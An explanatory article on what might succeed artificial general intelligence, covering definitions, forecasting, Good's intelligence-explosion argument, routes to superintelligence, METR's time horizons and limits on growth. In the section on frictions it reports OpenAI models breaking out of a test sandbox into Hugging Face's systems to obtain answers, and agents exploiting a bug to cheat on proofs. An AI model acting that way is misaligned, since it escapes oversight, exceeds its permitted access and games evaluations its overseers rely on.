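# What could succeed general machine intelligence, and how far such futures can be predicted

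## What does it mean to ask what follows general machine intelligence?

A general machine intelligence, or AGI (for artificial general intelligence), is a machine that performs most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical human. Some of the largest AI companies have declared that their goal is to build one, and a branch of forecasting is devoted to predicting when it will arrive. Fewer writers have asked what would come next. AGI's successor is whatever replaces it as the leading technology. That might be a stronger machine or something that AGI systems invent, or the next large change might be hard to describe in terms of intelligence. The question of what follows AGI draws on computer science and the older study of technological forecasting, and people in both fields use words like "superintelligence" and "prediction" so loosely that they can end up arguing about different claims.

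### AGI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, places AGI and superintelligence (ASI) on one scale. It defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as a machine system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The scale is based on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that averages a system's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate this score for a real machine, and the study uses it only as a guide to thinking. Because the scale is continuous, the exact position of each threshold matters little as long as the two are far apart.

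One definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets a very high bar. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. That is about as many people as work in a whole research field or a big corporation. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because better tools would keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence themselves and have it solve the problem, so no machine could ever pass the test. The definition excludes systems that excel in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and it places a machine at expert level in everything somewhere between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ASI.

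Definitions of AGI vary. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, list eight used in the field, some tied to economically valuable work and one to the automation of nearly all AI research. The choice of definition changes what counts as coming after AGI. If AGI means a machine that can run AI research by itself, it already includes much of what Genewein and colleagues treat as a route beyond AGI.

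By late 2026 AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They had also found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in computing. Genewein and colleagues also list a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security holes that it found in the core of the Linux operating system. AI was also speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast),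 and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. Everyday work is also messier than test problems. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the real-world tasks AI completes are much shorter than the best-known charts imply.

Whether this already amounts to AGI is in dispute. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". A comment in *Nature* early in 2026, quoted at length in treeofwoe's *Well, That Happened Fast*, declared the problem of creating AGI solved. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points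 out that neither man gave a definition or a test. A test might not have settled the dispute, because scores can depend heavily on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that drops a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. All these claims concern AGI, and the bar for superintelligence is much higher.

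### Three senses of "succeed"

Stronger machine intelligence can succeed AGI in the way that a faster aircraft succeeds a slower one. The standard example is superintelligence, a machine that does in one year what a research field does in ten. People might reach it by enlarging existing systems, finding new designs, joining many agents into collectives, or through recursive improvement, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

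The successor could also be a technology that AGI or a stronger version of it invents. A common example is molecular nanotechnology, which would build materials and devices molecule by molecule. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop it, or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, within a year or two of starting work. Neither technology has to be intelligent, so if one of them came to shape the economy and the balance of power more than AI did, the leading technology would no longer be a thinking machine.

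Examples of a different kind of development are harder to find. One candidate is a 2012 proposal by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which Genewein and colleagues summarise. In it, digital intelligences live in a purely computational world and keep improving it. They deal with the physical world because they want more computing power, which supports more inhabitants and richer simulations. Death may hardly matter to them, since a perfect backup can replace anyone who is lost. As their world speeds up, the only change they notice may be that the physical world outside seems to slow down. The proposal describes a new form of society, and measuring problem-solving ability would reveal little about it. It is still a borderline case, because the inhabitants are AI systems and a sceptic could classify the whole development under products. Clearer examples may be scarce because anyone describing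 such a development has to use existing concepts.

These senses overlap. For example, a superintelligence that AGI systems design is both a stronger machine and a product of AGI. It seems best to sort such cases by what makes the new thing important, which here is its greater intelligence. AGI could also have more than one successor. Genewein and colleagues think a series of upheavals across many areas of science and technology may describe the future better than one large step at the arrival of AGI.

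### Possibility, order and date

Predictions about any of these successors can vary in strength. The most modest claim only that something is possible. In 1903 the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and calculated that liquid fuels would leave the engine fast enough to carry a craft away from the Earth, while gunpowder would not. Epoch AI counts 41 years from that argument to the first rocket in outer space. His calculation did not predict when a rocket would get there, and it would have been sound even if governments had never paid for one, because it depended only on correct physics.

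A prediction of order places one development before or after another. Cotra's claim that nanotechnology would come a year or two after superhuman agents is mostly of this type, though it also specifies a delay. The claim could hold whether the agents arrive in 2030 or 2060, but it would be wrong if nanotechnology came first or if the agents worked for a decade without producing it. Evidence for such a claim would show that the later development requires the earlier one or is much easier because of it.

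Dates are harder to predict because they also depend on money, effort, politics and luck. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. For the full automation of labour, the median in the 2023 survey was 2116. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses a less demanding definition of AGI, the median fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that separate methods have moved in the same direction, but warn that all of them have serious limits. The survey estimate for outperforming humans changed by thirteen years in one year, so it is a weak basis for a plan that depends on getting the decade right.

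A forecast date also means little unless the forecaster says what is supposed to happen by then. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. In American manufacturing, for example, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster because software doesn't require new factory floors, but a forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and one who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

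Predicting a date for a technology implies that it is possible, and predicting dates for two technologies implies an order. The reverse implications do not hold. A missed date therefore does not refute the claim that the technology is possible, and it may not refute the predicted order either.

Scenarios differ from forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), describes a scenario as a coherent and plausible picture of a possible future, one of several alternatives, with no likelihood attached. A forecast picks out the outcome that its maker considers most likely. The same description can change category. According to the IPCC data site, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". Much writing about AI blurs this distinction. Naam, for instance, calls *AI 2027*, a well-known narrative of very rapid progress,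 a scenario but still counts it among the forecasts and checks its numbers against company data. That check is a fair test of the dates if its writers defend them as likely, but a poor test of a story meant to help people prepare. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners work out responses to plausible and grave contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. Adding detail makes a scenario more useful to rehearse, but it also makes the same story less probable as a forecast.

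### The last invention

Much of the habit of treating AGI as the end of the line goes back to one short argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With its unstated step filled in, the argument has four premises:

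1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses them.
3. A better designer than the people who built it can improve on what they built, and each improved machine can repeat the step.
4. The machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good argued from the first three premises that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Adding the fourth, he concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". The argument depends most on the third premise, and whether the repetition could go on for long is disputed. Retellings sometimes omit the fourth. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on organism.earth, ends the sentence just before it, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases the conclusion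 without it.

Good also thought it more likely than not that people would build the machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. That error does not undermine his argument about the order of events, which concerns what would follow the machine whenever it was built.

Good's argument starts from a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at everything, whereas AGI matches the median person, who cannot design an advanced AI system. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis that credits Good with the basic argument, Chalmers connects the two. He argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method that they can extend, and that extending it will yield a machine above the human level, to which Good's reasoning then applies. Anyone who calls AGI the last invention either relies on this extra step or confuses the two machines. The confusion is common, and *Will Humanity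 Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* criticizes writers for using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably.

Many writers stopped here for understandable reasons. Histories of technology usually list things that people invented, and Good seems to supply the final entry. His premise about docility then draws attention to a more urgent problem, since later inventions seem secondary if people cannot control the machine. The argument has also been widely repeated. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, quoted it in *Technological Singularity*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took it up again in 2014. James Barrat, in a text published by Gizmodo, called it a "simple and elegant proof" and remarked that discussions of the subject rarely leave it out. The argument's popularity came with a neglect of later inventions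 that continues today. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult particular later technologies would be to build.

Yet the conclusion is only that people would no longer need to invent. They could carry on anyway, and nothing in the argument suggests that invention would end. If the argument works, we should expect more inventions, because the inventors would be better. Good took it for granted that there would be later machines, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design them all. He did not claim to know how the later machines would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

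## How could machine intelligence develop beyond the human level?

In Good's argument, machines surpass human intelligence by designing better machines. Genewein and colleagues count this as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside more computing power, new algorithms and large groups of agents. Several routes could run at once, and progress on one could speed up the others. Tim Genewein, the study's first author, returned to the subject in an essay on 19 November 2026. Its title is a question about what comes after AGI, according to *成本狂降至 100 万分之一*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The essay keeps the four routes. *Что будет после AGI*, a Russian account of the essay, concludes that a policy limiting the computing power used for training might not stop progress, because development could continue along another route.

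### More computing power

The recent success of AI came mostly from training larger models on more data with more computing power. On many measures, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts a model's error by about the same proportion. Researchers can therefore use small models to predict fairly well how a much larger one of the same family will perform, although these predictions have sometimes failed.

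Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. An algorithm that reaches the same result with a third of the computing power is worth as much as three times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues build their estimate from three trends:

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years at that rate | Length of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times | About six decades |
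| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 times | 9,500 times | About a decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times | About a decade |

The yearly rates multiply to 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Ten years at that pace would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

Spending is the least secure factor. If it grew 2.5 times a year, a budget of $100 billion would reach about $950 trillion in a decade, several times the present output of the world economy. Unless AI makes the economy many times larger, spending growth has to slow well before then. The algorithmic factor is hard to measure. Some estimates put it at 6 rather than 3, a difference that would change the ten-year total by a factor of about a thousand.

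Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of AI work at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because suppliers compete. Genewein and colleagues call the likely result "cognitive industrialization," in which the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity even if the best models never improve again.

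The simplest argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence also relies on cheap copies. 一色 (2026), in *Google DeepMindが描く「AGIの次」*, a Japanese commentary on the study's June version, retells it as a thought experiment in which people can run 1,000 AGI systems and the underlying models then stop improving. If the number of systems grew tenfold a year, people could run 100 million of them five years later. Together they might outperform any human research field, although each would be no cleverer than before. Genewein's essay also gives a more cautious estimate that allows for physical and economic limits. The Russian account puts this at a thousand times as many agents by 2030 and a billion times as many within a decade, which still assumes nearly eightfold growth every year.

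Researchers know much less about how much the extra computing power would increase intelligence. If capability rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially. If each equal step in capability required ten times as much compute, tenfold annual growth in compute would add only one step a year. Chess programs, for example, play better when they can search more moves, but nobody could build a strong one by searching every possible game. The best programs depend on choosing well which moves to ignore, and better methods made that possible.

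### New algorithms

Most current models learn by predicting the next item in large collections of human-made data. Developers then train them further on particular tasks and freeze them. A frozen model can look things up and keep notes, but it does not keep learning from its work as a person does. Genewein and colleagues list other weaknesses, including unreliable planning and trouble with very long tasks. Many researchers are trying to fix these problems by adding to the existing design. A change of paradigm would go further, perhaps with a new kind of network or with hardware that works more like a brain.

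The past decade is evidence for gradual change. Algorithms became several times more efficient each year, mainly through many small improvements. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contributed less. Some theory also supports the view that prediction, combined with planning, could take the present approach much further, though Genewein and colleagues call these arguments incomplete. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner suspects that models trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones, in which case a new approach might be necessary.

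A forecaster can extend a trend in chip prices but has no trend to extend for a method nobody has invented. Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. They expect researchers to search harder for a new paradigm if scaling stops producing gains, so a slowdown in progress from scaling could lead to one.

### Large groups of agents

Organisations solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. Groups of AGI systems could divide labour in the same way, with some advantages over human organisations. Their operators could copy an experienced agent perfectly, start thousands of copies when work arrived and halt them afterwards. Large companies need layers of management partly because the chief executive cannot talk to everyone, but an AGI chief executive could. Agents could also trade services in a market, and superintelligence might emerge from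 that market without anyone designing it.

In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that if AI follows the pattern of earlier major transitions in evolution, the next explosion of intelligence will be plural, social and closely tied to people. They reject the usual picture of a single mind that raises itself to godlike power. Their argument rests on analogy and leaves open how capable such a society of agents would be.

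There is still little direct evidence about how well groups of agents perform. Early experiments have found that agents do better together on some tasks, but that coordination gets harder as the group grows. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's groups often consist of one general model given different instructions, so the gains come mostly from working in parallel. Human groups also gain from differences in expertise, and it is unclear whether near-identical copies can supply those. False beliefs can spread through a group as easily as true ones. The gains also depend on the task, since a thousand agents can check a thousand files at once but may not find one difficult idea a thousand times faster.

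### Recursive improvement

The most familiar form of recursive improvement is an AI system that writes better code or designs better chips for its successors. A system can also improve through data it generates itself, as the game program AlphaZero did by playing against itself, learning from the games and then playing better ones. In a third form, a group of agents divides its work more efficiently and uses the saved resources to add more agents, which allows further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues think that weak versions of recursive improvement are already under way, with people still involved at many points.

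The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Infobae reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It gave little weight to informal votes in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because people voted with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The result still exceeded the expectations of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who, as thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had expected AI to speed up research by only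 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. That analysis is in tension with METR's conclusion, and the redactions make it hard to tell which is right.

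Reactions have therefore differed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects the intelligence explosion in 2027 after all. Cotra, who works at METR, said some of the evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. A sceptic replied the report was missing too much, and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

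### A simple model of the loop

A short equation shows why people who accept the same data can expect such different futures:

dA/dt = cA^(1+f)

Here A is the level of AI capability, set to 1 at the start, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant c is the initial growth rate. The exponent f measures feedback, the balance between the help that better AI gives to research and the growing difficulty of that research. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^f. As AI improves, this rate rises if f is positive, stays constant if f is zero, and falls if f is negative.

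If c = 0.7 a year, capability at first grows at a rate that would double it in about a year. With f = 0, the solution is e^(0.7t), which is exponential growth, and capability doubles about once a year. With f = −0.5, the solution is (1 + 0.35t)^2. Capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

With f = 0.5 the solution is 1/(1 − 0.35t)^2. The first doubling takes about ten months, and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the formula reaches infinity when 0.35t = 1, after about 2.9 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the point where it becomes infinite is the mathematical singularity that gave the idea its name. Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must fail before that date, and the practical question is how far growth gets before it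 does.

| Years from the start | f = −0.5 | f = 0 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 4.06 | 11.1 |
| 2.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |

After three months the highest curve is less than 2 per cent above the lowest, and after six months about 6 per cent. By two and a half years it is 18 times as high as the lowest. Forecasting is harder than the table suggests, because c is also unknown. An exponential curve with c = 0.86 reaches the same level after one year as the explosive curve. Halfway through that year the two differ by only about 5 per cent, and measurements of AI progress are far less precise than that.

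The speed-up at Anthropic could mean that f is positive, since positive feedback makes the growth rate rise, but a one-off increase in c would look the same for a while. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new training method can raise the growth rate once without raising it again. To establish feedback, researchers would need to see the growth rate keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, and to rule out other causes for each increase.

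There is a further difficulty with A itself. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is on a thermometer. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on the measure chosen. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially appears as a straight line if its logarithm is plotted instead. The equation is useful for working out what an assumption implies, but its output depends on a number that nobody has measured.

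### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to track the pace of AI progress on one scale. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long it took them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

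The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. METR's earlier analysis treated the time people needed for each task as exact, although it sometimes came from a few attempts or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for that uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time might also change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

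Naam puts figures on the gap between test tasks and ordinary work. The real tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. If the length of real tasks that AI can complete doubled as quickly as the length of METR's test tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about a year and a half. Naam's more serious claim is that the length of real tasks grew much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October.

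The choice of 80 per cent matters because agents can improve rapidly while their success rates remain too low for anyone to leave them unsupervised. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate of its agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they did in March on tasks half as long. Results also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 35 per cent at launching them.

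Judgement remains harder to automate than coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new METR test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, but no computer can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Recursive improvement needs both coding and judgement, so the doubling time of 3.6 months may reflect progress in the parts of research that AI already does well more than progress in the loop as a whole.

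### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues list several frictions and pair each with something that might overcome it. They do not claim to know whether the frictions will be overcome.

A shortage of data is the most widely discussed limit on progress. Models have grown faster than the supply of new human writing, and one estimate is that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own raw output can make it worse. Developers can avoid this by giving a model extra computing time to work on a problem and then training the next model only on the improved answers, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. They can also let agents practise in simulations. These methods work best where a program can check the result, as it can in mathematics and coding but not in much of science and ordinary life. A shortage of data therefore looks more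 likely to make progress uneven than to stop it.

Cost may be a harder limit if progress depends on scale alone. Each new generation of models needs more chips, energy and money, and past a certain size a data centre's chips can spend more time waiting for data than calculating. Income from AI services could pay for part of the expansion, and more efficient algorithms would reduce the need for it. But investors have to fund the expansion before they see the returns, so the pace of AI progress depends on their confidence.

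Research in most fields also gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. A 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues rely on, estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, progress will slow unless the research workforce grows. Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many after about 15 months at the same cost. But the tenfold rate includes growth in spending, so it should not be used to calculate growth at constant cost. Without growth in spending, the rate is fourfold and the wait is about two years, still very short compared with the decades over which the human workforce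 grew.

This answers the objection only for the thinking part of research. Researchers also run experiments, and a larger workforce does not make a training run finish sooner or a chip factory go up faster. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra artificial researchers will spend much of their time waiting. They might need fewer experiments if they chose better ones, but models are still weak at that kind of judgement. According to Infobae, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the investigation, and said it had no confidence in the conclusion.

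Evaluation could become a problem for any route, because developers need to measure a system's abilities to improve them. By January 2026 METR (2026) had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not complete. Capable agents also exploit weak tests. In July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. 一色 notes that they used ordinary techniques but carried out about 17,600 operations in four and a half days.

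A loop that rewarded cheating would produce systems that were better only at passing tests. AI could help prevent this by writing new tests and watching for cheating. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Other agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. In a real laboratory, such objections would be of limited use unless someone had arranged to listen to them.

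Finally, people might choose to slow down. A serious accident or heavy job losses could lead governments to cap AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive had already called for a slower pace before METR published its report. Competition discourages such limits, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind others economically and militarily, and development can move to places with weaker rules. This friction is the hardest to include in a growth model because it depends least on technical facts.

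### Can explosive growth last?

The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these frictions in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which Genewein and colleagues cite when they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, so each improvement takes more effort than the last. He adds that the speed of a process with many steps is limited by its slowest step, and that physical resources are limited. Even when computing power has grown exponentially, performance in many fields has risen much more slowly. In the growth model, these are reasons to expect f to be negative, or to become negative soon after AI begins to speed up research. Thorstad also holds that predictions of such extraordinary growth require correspondingly strong evidence.

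Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept much of this and answer that the growth need not last long. In the model with f = 0.5, capability reaches 100 times its starting level after about 2.6 years. If frictions ended the explosion then, there would be no singularity, but the world would already have changed. The curve would be S-shaped, with a steep middle and a flat top, which Genewein and colleagues consider typical of growth in finite systems. They add that nobody knows where the top lies for AI research, because its automation has only just begun. Thorstad's strong case against endless growth is therefore considerably weaker against a burst of a few years. Even a short burst requires positive feedback, however, and the evidence for that is the contested speed-up at one company.

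Superintelligence may not need an explosion. With steady exponential growth, or even slower growth, people could still run far more copies of an AGI each year and organise them better. 一色 reports the study's view that progress would stop exactly at the human level only if several of the frictions proved impossible to overcome. The study suggests, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to stall before reaching AGI or to pass fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence.

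## Which technologies could advanced AI produce, and how soon?

If AI passes the human level, most of its effect on the world will come from what it discovers and builds. Ajeya Cotra has made one of the boldest forecasts, that superhuman AI agents will develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI divides the reasoning behind it into two steps. First, AI companies automate their own research, and recursive improvement carries their systems far beyond human experts. Second, enough of those systems can build almost anything in a couple of years. Epoch AI considers the first step quite plausible. The second holds only if a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing limiting technology today.

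Few people have estimated how soon advanced AI could produce specific technologies. A nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, and we can't work out how hard nanotechnology is from the number of AI workers. Economists have mostly estimated AI's effect on GDP, but world output could rise a hundredfold whether or not anyone learns to upload a brain. Other writers argue from biology, where a population of fruit flies can double in days. This shows that physical things can multiply fast, but factories may differ too much from flies for the comparison to hold.

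Epoch AI wants some researchers to take one technology at a time, in three steps:

1. Define the technology concretely. One example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State what the AI is like: how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, what chips they need and what machines they can control.
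3. Estimate how long these workers would take, or what resources they would need.

The answer is conditional, so other people can change an assumption and see how the date changes. It can also serve as an upper bound on how long more capable systems would take. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too, and we can conclude this without modeling the smarter systems.

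### Working out what physics allows

The proposal extends exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether a technology is possible and how people could build it, without saying when. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is the standard example:

Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the change in speed the rocket can achieve, v is its exhaust speed, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. The logarithm appears because a rocket has to accelerate the fuel it has not yet burned. Solving for the mass ratio gives m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v), so the fuel requirement rises exponentially with the required change in speed.

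Reaching low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Liquid hydrogen burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so fuel must make up about 88 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. Fitting the tanks, engines and cargo into the other 12 per cent is difficult but feasible. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres per second, which is generous for gunpowder, less than 1 per cent remains for everything except fuel, and nobody knows how to build a rocket that light.

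The positive half of this result has held up better than the negative half. In 1961 American engineers put a satellite into orbit with a rocket that burned only solid fuel, using better propellants than gunpowder and dropping empty stages on the way up. One workable design is enough to show that a technology is possible, but a failed design rules out only itself and similar designs.

Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites also began with simple physics. The higher a satellite orbits, the longer each orbit takes, and at about 36,000 kilometres above the equator an orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth. A satellite there stays over the same spot, and three of them can relay radio, television and telephone calls across nearly the whole world. Epoch AI credits Clarke with anticipating the technology by about 19 years. He imagined crewed space stations and engineers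 instead built small automatic satellites, but his argument about orbits applied to both.

Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) set out designs for molecular nanotechnology, devices that would assemble products from molecules, but no one has built one yet. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) accept that such devices are possible under current physics and call this the easy part. Estimating when, how or whether anyone could build them is much harder. They cite one design for a self-copying assembler that would weigh far less than a bacterium, but add that there is no known way to engineer it. The delay since 1992 is not evidence that the designs are impossible, because Tsiolkovsky's argument that rockets could reach space took longer to be realized. But the designs give no basis for predicting whether the delay will be one year or a hundred.

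Epoch AI admits that it picked its rocket and satellite examples to make a point, and that a full list of such proposals might look much worse. Successes are easy to recall because each became a familiar technology, and people who write its history look for whoever thought of it first. Nobody does this for proposals that came to nothing. In 1995, for example, the physicists Lackner and Wendt described a colony of robots that would turn desert soil, air and sunlight into solar panels and more robots. They called the robots auxons, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field. Discover's *Robot Build Thyself* reports that a colony the size of a football field would double every six months and could cover the continent in ten years. These figures are inconsistent, because twenty doublings of a football field make about 5,600 square kilometres, roughly the size of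 Delaware, and covering North America would take about 16 years. Three decades later no such colony exists, though the physics may have been sound.

### Probes to every reachable galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering to work out what it would take for humanity to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They want to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. If humanity could easily send such probes, older civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now.

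Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and to automate any task that anyone can perform. They therefore treat self-copying machines and AI as attainable "over the next few millennia", since acorns copy themselves and brains think. They give the self-copying part of the probe a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas that assumed very little new technology.

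The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the sun, built with material from dismantling Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. Half the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put in place. Each batch of collectors powers the removal of more material. On these figures, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last four.

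Electromagnetic guns then launch the probes, which carry rockets only to slow down on arrival. The last two columns of the table show how long the swarm would have to devote all its power to the launches.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass with 30 g payload | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Time with 30 g payload | Time with 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
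| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
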